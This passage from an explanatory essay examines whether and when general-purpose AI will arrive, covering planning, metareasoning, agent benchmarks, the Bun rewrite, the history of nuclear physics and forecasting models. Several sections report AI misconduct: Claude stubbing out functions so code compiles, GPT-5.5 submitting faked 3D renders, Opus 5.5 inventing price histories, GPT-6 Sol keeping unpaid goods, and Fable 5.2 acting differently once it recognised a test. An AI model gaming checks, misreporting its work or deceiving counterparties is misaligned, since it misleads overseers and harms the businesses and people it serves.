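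Much of the work of inventing concepts comes before there is any problem to solve. The mathematician Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, calls his second-best theorem "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right. The preliminaries are even easier, so the achievement was setting up the subject that way. Nicholas Williams writes in *Proofs and Prompts* that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are.

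AI's best-known results are weak evidence on whether machines can build new concepts on old ones, because people had already stated the problems and defined the terms used in them. The results are very strong evidence that machines can use existing concepts, including in places where experts had not thought to apply them, and good evidence that machines can find techniques that others can reuse. We cannot tell from them whether a machine left to choose its own questions would have thought to ask about anything as fruitful as the zeros of the Riemann zeta function.

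### Research without a proof checker

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. It judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

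In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models. None met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, however, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

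This is hard to reconcile with the mathematics results if both measure a single research ability. The difference in feedback probably explains much of the gap. When thousands of agents try to prove a theorem, Lean rejects the failed attempts, so the system can keep trying until one works, and a conventional first idea wastes only computing time. No such check rejects a conventional research plan, so the model itself has to recognize that the plan is dull and that a better one may exist. *TasteVal* provided a hint of the same weakness when Claude Opus 5.0 lost its lead over human experts on tasks where it had to devise its own measure of progress.

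Epoch's study is small, and its staff graded the work by hand, so its figures reflect what one organisation values. It also tested general-purpose models on everyday work, while OpenAI's largest mathematical results came from an unreleased model with far more computing power. A similar model with as much computing power might have done better on Epoch's tasks, though more attempts help only if there is a way to pick out the best one.

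Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. This matters more for cumulative learning than for any single task, because researchers build on the results they judged good enough to keep. A model that overrates its first attempts will put them in its notes or its successor's training data, and later work will start from them.

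## Can machines plan over long periods and direct their own thinking?

Research projects can last for months, and a poor early choice can waste most of that time. Russell considered long-term planning the most important ability machines lacked. In his interview with getAbstract, he illustrated the difficulty by saying that AlphaGo could look 60 or more moves ahead, but driving to work takes tens of millions of motor commands.

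### Why step-by-step search fails

The number of possible plans multiplies with every step, so AlphaGo had to learn to ignore most moves. Even if it considered only three moves at each turn, there would be 3⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, sequences of 60 moves, and it could follow only a tiny share of them.

Even after ignoring bad options, a machine planning the commute would have too many plans to compare. If the commute takes ten million commands, and the right one is obvious in all but one of every ten thousand cases, 1,000 choices remain. With two options for each, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible plans.

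High-level actions such as "take the motorway" make the problem manageable. Suppose the planner divides the commute into ten large actions, each large action into ten medium ones, and each medium action into ten of the small choices, with two options for each action or choice. It then has one planning problem at the top level, ten at the middle level and 100 at the bottom. Each problem has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible plans, so there are 111 × 1,024 = 113,664 plans to compare. The driver can set off after solving the first problem at each level, which means comparing 3,072 plans, and work out the rest on the way.

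The planner has fewer plans to consider because the numbers of possible plans for each part are added together instead of multiplied. This works only if the parts hardly affect one another and the planner can roughly predict what each large action will achieve. If the station car park is full, "park at the station" fails, and the planner has to change the larger plan that includes it.

### Where high-level actions come from

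Hierarchical planners date from the 1970s. Programs such as Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH (1975) started with large actions and broke them into smaller ones, but people had to write down the large actions and how to carry them out.

In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh brought the same idea to reinforcement learning. They defined an option, their term for a high-level action, as three things:

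o = (I, π, β)

I is the set of situations in which the option can start, π is the rule for choosing small actions while it runs, and β gives the probability of stopping in each situation. For a robot with the option "leave the room", I is every position in the room, π heads for the door, and β is 0 until the robot reaches the door and 1 when it gets there. The value of starting option o in situation s is:

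Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)]

Here k is the number of steps the option takes, r₁ to rₖ are the rewards along the way, γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and V(s′) is the value of the situation where the option ends. Once a robot has learned the option's value, it can treat the whole walk to the door as one action. Sutton and colleagues gave a learner in a simulated four-room building options for walking to each doorway, and it worked out the route to a goal one room at a time instead of one square at a time.

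However, they had supplied the doorway options themselves. Machines have trouble inventing good options because rewarding success at a single task does little to encourage them. A robot can do anything with small actions that it can do with options, so options help mainly by making learning faster, especially on later tasks. When Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Precup (2017) had a program learn options from rewards alone, the options tended either to shrink to a single step or to grow until one option did the whole task.

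Language models largely avoid the problem of inventing high-level actions because human writing is full of them. People have named actions such as "book a venue" and "get three quotes", and have described what they achieve and what usually goes wrong. A model trained on this writing can produce a sensible plan for a conference without inventing any of the actions in it. Human writing helps less where people have no useful words for the actions, for example in the fine control of a robot's hand or a field that nobody has worked in yet.

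### The value of a computation

Russell's list also included managing one's own thinking, which researchers call metareasoning. Russell had worked on this long before *Human Compatible*, in a 1991 book with Eric Wefald, *Do the Right Thing*. They treated thinking as an action that takes time and may lead to a better choice. The value of a computation c is:

VOC(c) = E[EU(a₁)] − EU(a₀) − cost(c)

Here a₀ is the action the decision-maker would take now, a₁ is the action it would choose after the computation, and E averages over the results the computation might give. The last term is the utility lost through the delay.

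For example, a driver knows that the motorway takes 40 minutes and guesses that the back road takes 44. Studying the map would show whether the back road takes 30 minutes or 58, which are equally likely. The driver would take the motorway without studying the map, but would take whichever road is faster after studying it, so the expected journey would fall from 40 minutes to (30 + 40) / 2 = 35. If studying the map takes two minutes, its value is 40 − 35 − 2 = 3 minutes. If it takes six minutes, its value is −1 minute, and the driver should leave without studying it.

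A computation that cannot change the decision wastes time, however accurate it is. For example, a driver gains nothing by checking whether the back road takes 42 or 46 minutes if they would take the motorway in either case.

Working out the value of a computation also takes time, so practical systems use rough rules. One is to value each computation as if it were the last before acting. This can make a system stop computing too early. Suppose the back road has two uncertain stretches and is faster only if both are clear. Checking just one stretch cannot change the driver's choice, so a driver following the rule checks neither, although checking both might be worthwhile.

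### Thinking too long or too little

Reasoning models have partly learned to direct their own thinking. Developers train them with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked, which makes them more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way in 2025, the model's reasoning grew longer as training went on, and it began to go back over its earlier steps, though nobody had programmed it to do either.

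If the reward depends only on the answer, though, the model loses no reward by taking longer. Xingyu Chen and colleagues (2024) gave an example in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, where one early reasoning model worked out that sum 13 times in a single reply. Developers can discourage this by also rewarding shorter reasoning.

Models also gave up on good ideas too soon. Yue Wang and colleagues found in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) that early reasoning models often jumped between approaches, and that most of their wrong answers contained an approach that would have worked. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave models increasingly difficult puzzles. The models thought for longer at first, but less on the hardest puzzles, even though they had room to continue. Critics replied that some of the puzzles were impossible and others needed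 answers too long to write out. Stopping early is right if more thought will not help, but it is harder to defend for the Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles, because a simple method solves it at any size.

Those models are old, and newer ones get more done in a given time. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of using ordinary computer programs, taking about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Some of the time saved may come from faster computation rather than better choices about what to think about.

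The best results can still take a lot of thinking. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to reach the top score on one index of AI ability, and wrote almost four times as much as the typical competing model. That may be worthwhile for checking a contract overnight, but not for someone waiting for a reply. The cost term in the formula depends on the user's circumstances, which a model often does not know, so developers leave some of the metareasoning to users by letting them set how much effort a model makes.

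A model also has to notice when its work is not finished. Models failed to do this in the research tasks Hong studied, where they relied on their first attempts even though a second would often have been worth the time.

### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can carry out a whole project that someone paid for. It uses 240 projects, most of them from experienced freelancers, across 23 kinds of work, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The typical project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took over 100 hours and cost more than $10,000.

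For each project, an AI agent receives the client's brief and the files the freelancer had. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects where the agent's work passes.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Judges found poor quality in about 46% of all the agents' submissions, incomplete work in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. Failures included videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents that could not check their work and fix mistakes, particularly when checking meant looking at a building design or playing a game.

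By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. US export controls interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, but the score would have been 14.6% even if Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22. Part of the gain came from the software around the model. A second agent, acting as a demanding client, checked the files against the brief and sent the work back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.

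The best score had risen more than sixfold since October 2025, and newer models have probably raised it further. Fable 5 still failed on more than 80% of projects. The standard is the freelancer's own work, and a second freelancer with the same brief would probably fall short on some projects too. The index doesn't measure how often that would happen, so we can't tell how far Fable 5 is from human performance.

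METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has found that programming tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. 新智元 reports that this pattern did not hold across the index, where project length was not the main obstacle. An agent might finish a long report but fail at a short animation because it cannot see that the movement looks wrong.

AI is still weak at checking work, even when checking is its whole task. In July, AI judges rated GPT-5.5's success almost three times as high as human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could detect this only by opening the 3D model. This weakness matters more in longer projects.

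### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Software is easier to check, and one large project shows how much difference that makes. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did it. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns both Bun and Claude, but he also details what went wrong.

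Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide. After a trial on three files, he ran the system on all 1,448. At peak, about 64 copies of Claude were running at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, two others looked for mistakes in it, and a fourth made the corrections. None of the code worked once it was all written, so the copies fixed about 16,000 errors that stopped it from running, and then the failures in Bun's existing tests. After 11 days the new version passed every test, at a cost of about $165,000.

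Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. That may be optimistic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, because other engineers keep adding features to the old version. Bun's rewrite avoided most of that problem by finishing in 11 days.

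The system needed a person to notice when it was going wrong. Within two minutes of starting on the full set of files, copies of Claude were undoing one another's work, and Sumner had to forbid the commands that caused this. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, or translate into a runnable program, Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with empty ones that compiled but did nothing. He changed the instructions to stop this too. The finished version introduced 19 known faults that the tests had missed, all of which have since been fixed.

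The project followed a hierarchical plan with a person at the top. Sumner decided to translate everything at once, stay close to the original code and work through the stages in order. Claude planned the levels below and wrote the procedures that its other copies followed. No single copy had to keep track of the whole project, because the guide, the lists of errors and the tests showed what remained to be done. This is very strong evidence that AI can carry out a long plan when each step can be checked, but weaker evidence that it can choose the plan.

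### Running a business for a year

An agent running a business has to decide more for itself. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Over long runs, the models often lost track of what they were doing, even though each task was simple.

A harder version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 and a simulated year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and reliable ones can go out of business. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end. Results from autumn 2026, including those in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), were as follows:

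| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

The best models now work steadily through the whole year, largely overcoming the problem that the first version exposed, but they still make far less money than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance. That estimate is not based on the results of a person running the machine.

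Newer models did not always do better. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled a paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap. It placed small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it bargained weakly. Its score may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run a real shop, unless it would be just as suspicious there.

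The balance also doesn't show how a model earned the money. Opus 5.5 made up price histories to get better deals, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. In a real business, such tricks could lead to lawsuits or leave the owner without suppliers, possibly long after the year's accounts closed.

At the end of November 2026, Andon Labs let models start real businesses. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each set up five, with $1,000 for each business and no human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little. Fable 5.2 made 11 sales but lost about $203 per business, based on the accounts in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. A test this short rewards a model for not investing at all. Most new businesses run by people would also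 lose money in their first three days, so the losses are weak evidence of how well models plan over longer periods.

Games give quicker feedback on long plans. In *Slay the Spire*, a player builds a deck of cards, and an early choice can decide a fight much later. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the game to winning over 90% of their runs at its basic difficulty. However, a game's rules stay the same, and a player who loses can start again.

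### Years, other people and physical work

In 2022, Russell expected that AI would need a conceptual breakthrough to make decisions over long timescales. AI has since completed projects that would take people months or years, mostly by combining language models with reinforcement learning, written notes and repeated checks. This suggests that no further breakthrough is needed for projects with a clear goal and quick feedback. Russell also had much longer plans in mind. He described to getAbstract levels of decision-making that range from small turns of the steering wheel to raising children and having a successful career.

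None of these tests reaches the upper levels. The Remote Labor Index excludes work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. It also excludes physical work, projects that involve dealing with the client, such as tutoring, and jobs that require a team, such as project management. Mollick (2026) makes a similar point in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* about defining AGI by tasks done on a computer, since using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

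Plans that involve other people are harder partly because people have plans of their own. A manager who reorganises a department has to predict who will resist and who will leave, and keep promises made months earlier. Physical work adds the risk of mistakes that nobody can undo, such as pouring a building's foundations in the wrong place, whereas Sumner's copies of Claude could fix broken code the next day.

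Planning is hardest to test when the goal takes years to reach. Developers replace their leading models every few months, so a model that started a ten-year trial would be obsolete long before it ended. A simulation is faster, but its designers have to decide in advance what can happen in it, and much of the difficulty of a ten-year plan comes from events nobody anticipated.

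## Why might the date be impossible to predict?

Russell gives no date because he thinks progress depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, and these can come without warning. He told getAbstract that breakthroughs "can happen overnight". By his account, Ernest Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, declared atomic energy impossible on 11 September 1933, and Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

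### What happened in September 1933

Rutherford was speaking about transmutation, the change of one chemical element into another, at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. Physicists had recently learned to cause transmutation by firing protons at atomic nuclei. When a proton split a lithium nucleus, the fragments carried far more energy than the proton had. But only a tiny share of the protons hit a nucleus, so the apparatus used much more energy than it released.

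Rutherford called splitting atoms with proton beams "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that anyone who looked to it for power was "talking moonshine". *The Times* reported his remarks, which the physics blog Backreaction quotes in *Advent calendar #23* (2011). Backreaction points out that his view was perfectly reasonable for proton beams. *Nature*'s report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), also printed the moonshine remark, and described the neutron, a particle discovered only the year before, as a very powerful weapon of research.

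Accounts of the speech differ on how far ahead Rutherford was looking. One limits his remark to the means and knowledge of the time. In another, which Arthur Eve printed in his 1939 biography, Rutherford thought people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy on a commercially useful scale, a strong claim but weaker than "impossible". Newspapers simplified the speech almost at once. On 13 September, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved hopes of harnessing atomic energy to be moonshine. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy and played down the prospect to delay a terrible weapon. If Jenkin is right, the remark was not a sincere forecast.

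Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in London. He thought of a way round the problem as he crossed Southampton Row. A nucleus repels protons because both have a positive charge, but a neutron has no charge and can enter easily. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, those two could release four, then eight, and so on. After 80 doublings the reaction would involve about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

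The historian Richard Rhodes and the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* both date this to 12 September, though Rhodes puts it in the morning and the society in the afternoon. Szilard later could not remember whether the meeting had been in August, September or October.

Szilard also did not know which element would work. The historian Alex Wellerstein examines the patent Szilard applied for in 1934 on the nuclear history blog Restricted Data. Its main example passed neutrons back and forth between carbon and beryllium and relied on bound pairs of neutrons, which nobody had observed. That reaction would not have multiplied. The patent also suggested a reaction in beryllium alone, which would have multiplied but would have absorbed energy instead of releasing it. Wellerstein concludes that Szilard had described neither a bomb nor really a reactor, and that physicists were reasonable to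 ignore him.

Chemists in Berlin discovered the missing piece, fission (the splitting of uranium nuclei), in late 1938. The first chain reaction ran on 2 December 1942, and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. The idea may have come overnight, but the reactor took nine years and the bomb almost twelve. The story supports Russell's point that an expert's doubts are a poor guide to what someone else may think of next, but it does not show that a technology can appear the day after experts dismiss it.

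The date of the first atomic weapon was still hard to predict once the idea existed. In 1939 Szilard helped write a letter warning the US government about atomic weapons. The If Anyone Builds It campaign observes that he could not have told the government that the first one would be ready to test in six years. This was partly because the date depended on how much governments would spend, which they had not yet decided.

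### Five to 500 years

John McCarthy's estimate of five to 500 years, which Russell endorsed in 2022, comes from an interview printed in the *Detroit Free Press* in September 1977. McCarthy said that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and that it needed the Einsteins first. He meant that AI mainly lacked ideas, and that a large engineering effort should wait for them.

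A forecaster can assign probabilities even to a range as wide as McCarthy's five to 500 years. If a forecaster thinks a wait of five to 50 years is as likely as one of 50 to 500, the median year, counting from 1977, is 2027. McCarthy offered no such probabilities, and another forecaster could spread them differently and get a much later median.

Russell wrote in 2022 that the 1977 estimate of five to 500 years was still true. If he meant five to 500 years from 2022, then the earliest plausible date was still five years away after 45 years of research, even though he describes the progress since 1977 as dramatic. These claims are consistent only if past progress is almost no guide to how much work remains.

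### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general reason to doubt such forecasts in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His target was historicism, by which he meant theories, such as Marxism, that claim to predict the course of history scientifically. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his argument in five steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
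2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for predicting history.
5. Therefore historicism fails.

The argument depends on its second step, which Popper defended by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If a mathematician could say today exactly what proof she will find next year, she would already have the proof. Popper admitted that this did not strictly prove the second step, and later tried to prove it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he argued that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results.

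By the same argument, if general-purpose AI requires an idea nobody has had, nobody can schedule when that idea will arrive. Szilard could not have planned to use fission in 1933 because he did not know it existed.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper gets his conclusion from a definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, then nobody has it now, but that doesn't prove that any important future knowledge exists. Similarly, students cannot know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, but the exam may not contain any such questions. The objection is logically correct, but it does little to help forecasters because, as the article also accepts, the history of science is full of discoveries that nobody anticipated.

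Popper's argument applies to AI only if a further breakthrough is needed, and it cannot show that one is needed.

People can also foresee an invention in outline without knowing how to make it. Mises Wire mentions people who, at the start of the twentieth century, expected television. In *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel that Szilard had read, H. G. Wells described atomic bombs long before anyone knew how to make one. Wells dated the discovery of artificial radioactivity to 1933, within months of the real date, but that was luck, and he set his atomic war too late, in 1956.

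Popper's argument allows predictions that certain things will happen under certain conditions. It rules out forecasts of history only to the extent that new knowledge affects history. Popper also did not deny that trends exist and can be useful, but he argued that a trend is not a law, so anyone relying on one has to explain first why it should continue.

Most importantly for AI, the argument concerns what people will discover, not how often. An insurer cannot say which houses will burn down next year but can estimate how many will. Similarly, a forecaster may be able to estimate the chance of a breakthrough without knowing what it will be. The physicist Enrico Fermi made a similar estimate after the discovery of fission. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when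 his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, answered "10 percent". Rabi did not think 10% was remote. Three years later Fermi directed the first chain reaction. His estimate was not necessarily wrong, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

### How long might four breakthroughs take?

We can turn such estimates into a timeline by using a hazard rate, which here is the yearly chance of a breakthrough that hasn't happened yet. Suppose general-purpose AI needs four more breakthroughs, the number on Russell's list of missing abilities, and each has a constant chance of about 10% a year while people are working on it. The average wait for each breakthrough is then ten years.

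If each breakthrough depends on the one before, they must come one after another. The chance that all four have arrived within t years is then:

F(t) = 1 − e⁻ˣ(1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6), where x = t/10

The four terms in the bracket correspond to having made none, one, two or three of the breakthroughs by then. The median time to success is about 37 years. The chance of success is 10% within 17 years and 90% within 67.

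If researchers can pursue all four at once, the formula is simpler:

F(t) = (1 − e⁻ˣ)⁴

Here 1 − e⁻ˣ is the chance that any one breakthrough has arrived, and the fourth power is the chance that all of them have. The median falls to about 18 years, with a 10% to 90% range of about 8 to 37 years. It remains well above ten years because success comes only when the last of the four arrives.

These ranges are wide even though they assume the forecaster knows both the number of breakthroughs and their rate. In reality, a forecaster knows neither. A forecaster could try to estimate the rate from history. If AI research had produced four comparable breakthroughs in the past 40 years, the best estimate of the average wait would be ten years, but a 95% confidence interval for that average would run from about 4 to 37 years. People would also disagree about which advances to count.

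To see how much this matters, suppose that every breakthrough has the same average wait, equally likely to be 3, 10 or 30 years, and that the number of breakthroughs needed is equally likely to be two, four or eight. The table gives the median wait in years, with the 10% to 90% range in brackets.

| What is uncertain | One after another | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Only the timing of each breakthrough | 37 (17–67) | 18 (8–37) |
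| Also the rate | 35 (8–143) | 18 (4–74) |
| Also the number | 39 (10–94) | 19 (7–38) |
| Also both | 34 (6–182) | 17 (4–77) |

The medians barely change, but the ranges grow much wider. When the breakthroughs come one after another, the top of the range is four times the bottom in the first row and about 30 times in the last. The first row comes closest to a limit in principle, because within this model only knowledge of the discoveries themselves would narrow it. The extra width in the other rows, which comes mostly from not knowing the rate, is a practical limit that evidence about the rate or the number of breakthroughs could reduce.

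If the rate of breakthroughs is unknown, it may also be reasonable for a forecaster to keep pushing the date back. Suppose the average wait for a single breakthrough is equally likely to be 3, 10 or 30 years, which makes the expected wait about 14 years. If ten years pass without success, the 3-year average becomes very unlikely and the 30-year average becomes the most likely, so the expected further wait rises to about 23 years.

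The model's biggest simplification is a constant rate. In mathematics the rate rose: 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were solved in six months, when a forecaster relying on the record before 2026 would have expected at most two. The waits in the table will all be shorter if AI speeds up AI research in the same way, and longer if funding runs out or the remaining problems are harder.

### No fire alarm

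Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people should not wait for a clear signal that the technology is close, because there may never be one that everyone accepts.

He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time. In groups of three, somebody reported it only 38% of the time. When two of the three were actors who ignored the smoke, the remaining student reported it 10% of the time. The students looked to one another, saw calm faces and stayed calm themselves.

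Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm lets people leave without feeling foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire, since many alarms are drills, but it doesn't give people that shared knowledge. He expected nothing comparable to an alarm for AGI. Researchers would see more and more impressive systems, as the students saw smoke, but there would never be a point when they could all comfortably agree that it was time to act.

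His second claim was that important inventions often look decades away a few years before they arrive, even to the people working on them. His examples included Fermi's 10% and Wilbur Wright, who told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew in 1903.

Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of AI experts for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, a common-sense test that AI passed in 2019, soon after the two years were up. The panel had sounded sure that AGI was decades away, yet found it hard to name things AI would still be unable to do in two years.

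The first claim is well supported. Since researchers cannot agree on what AGI is, they are unlikely to agree on a sign that it is near. The second is about how technologies usually develop, and a few striking examples are not enough to establish it.

Yudkowsky did not infer that AGI was imminent. He and Nate Soares take the same position on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that "nobody knows right now" whether smarter-than-human AI is imminent or incalculably far off, though some people will claim to know. They think there is a strong chance that nobody will know until it is too late for an international response. They argue for acting soon because of how dangerous they think the technology would be, not because they expect it by a particular date.

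### Are sudden breakthroughs typical?

The anecdotes about flight and nuclear energy are weak evidence because people remember them for how quickly the doubters were proved wrong. Suppose experts say that each of 100 technologies is fifty years away, and two arrive within five years. People writing about experts' mistakes will cite those two, even if the forecasts for the other 98 were about right or too optimistic.

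The stories also become more dramatic in retelling. The If Anyone Builds It website says that Wilbur Wright expected flight to take a thousand years, but Yudkowsky's earlier essay and Wright's own later account both say fifty. The site's better-documented example is a 1903 *New York Times* article that joked, at inventors' expense, that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew two months and eight days later, but the article was not a forecast by people who studied flight.

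Fusion power has taken much longer than predicted. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. Seventy years later, no fusion power station was supplying electricity. Physicists had understood the basic reaction since the 1930s, and the United States had tested a fusion device, the forerunner of the hydrogen bomb, by 1952. The slow part was keeping an extremely hot gas stable and getting out more energy than the whole machine consumed. An outside observer in 1955 had no obvious way to tell that this would be so much harder than building a bomb.

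A fairer test would start from many technologies instead of the memorable ones. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, attempted this in an investigation of discontinuous progress published in 2020. Its researchers looked for sudden jumps in records of progress across a range of technologies, such as ship size, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives. They measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If a record had been improving by one unit a year and then rose by 120 units at once, they counted that as a jump of 120 years.

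They found only ten clear jumps of more than a century, along with dozens of smaller or less certain ones. People had suggested many of the cases because they seemed likely to contain a jump, so large jumps are probably rarer among technologies in general.

This only partly weakens the idea that AI ability will leap without any warning. One of the ten jumps was nuclear weapons, Russell's own example. They advanced energy released per kilogram by thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate, although they were not clearly a jump in energy per dollar. The study also measured results rather than ideas. Szilard's insight in 1933 would not have shown up in records of energy production, because nobody produced useful energy from it for years. A breakthrough can therefore come without warning, but if its effects are gradual, observers may get some warning once the idea is being put to use.

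### If no breakthrough is needed

Russell's reason for giving no date no longer holds if known methods are enough. Since 2019, AI has narrowed several of the gaps he listed, but it is still unclear whether known methods will close the rest, so a forecaster has to allow for both possibilities.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that today's methods are enough, and is sure that if they are, developers will succeed within ten years. If they aren't, four breakthroughs must come one after another, with an average wait of ten years for each. The chance of success within ten years is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 51%. A second forecaster, who is certain that the four breakthroughs are needed, would put it at 2%. Almost all of the difference comes from their judgements about whether today's methods are enough. Popper's argument and the 1933 story don't help with that judgement.

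Even then, the date would not be certain. Fusion power has taken decades longer than expected, although its basic principles are known. AI developers might run short of chips, electricity or money, or find that a method that works in software fails in a hospital. But forecasters already know about these obstacles, so they can study them and update their estimates as spending and results change.

An unpredictable date may still be near, although people sometimes treat it as distant. To be 95% confident that general-purpose AI will not arrive within ten years, a forecaster must put the hazard rate, which is the chance that it arrives in a given year if it hasn't already, at no more than about 0.5% on average. To be 95% confident that it will arrive within ten years, the forecaster must put the rate at about 26% or more. Both are strong claims about the rate, so someone who says that nobody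 can know the rate cannot justify either.

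## What dates do experts give, and how have earlier dates turned out?

Nobody can derive the rate of AI progress from first principles, but forecasters can ask researchers. Russell declines to name a year, but thousands of other AI researchers have named one when asked, as have panels that include people with good forecasting records.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues put nearly the same questions to AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 survey, they looked up everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), they found email addresses for 92% of these researchers. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. They offered each participant $50.

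Only 15% of the researchers invited to take Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) responded. One reader suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI were less likely to open the survey and would have answered it differently. Grace and her co-authors found that most groups responded at similar rates, although authors with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average. These checks compared people's careers, so they can't rule out a difference in opinions. The survey's best-known result is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. If the 85% who did not answer would have put that chance at about 26% on average, the figure for the whole group would be about 30%.

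These are the years in which the combined forecast reached 50%:

| Survey | Respondents | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

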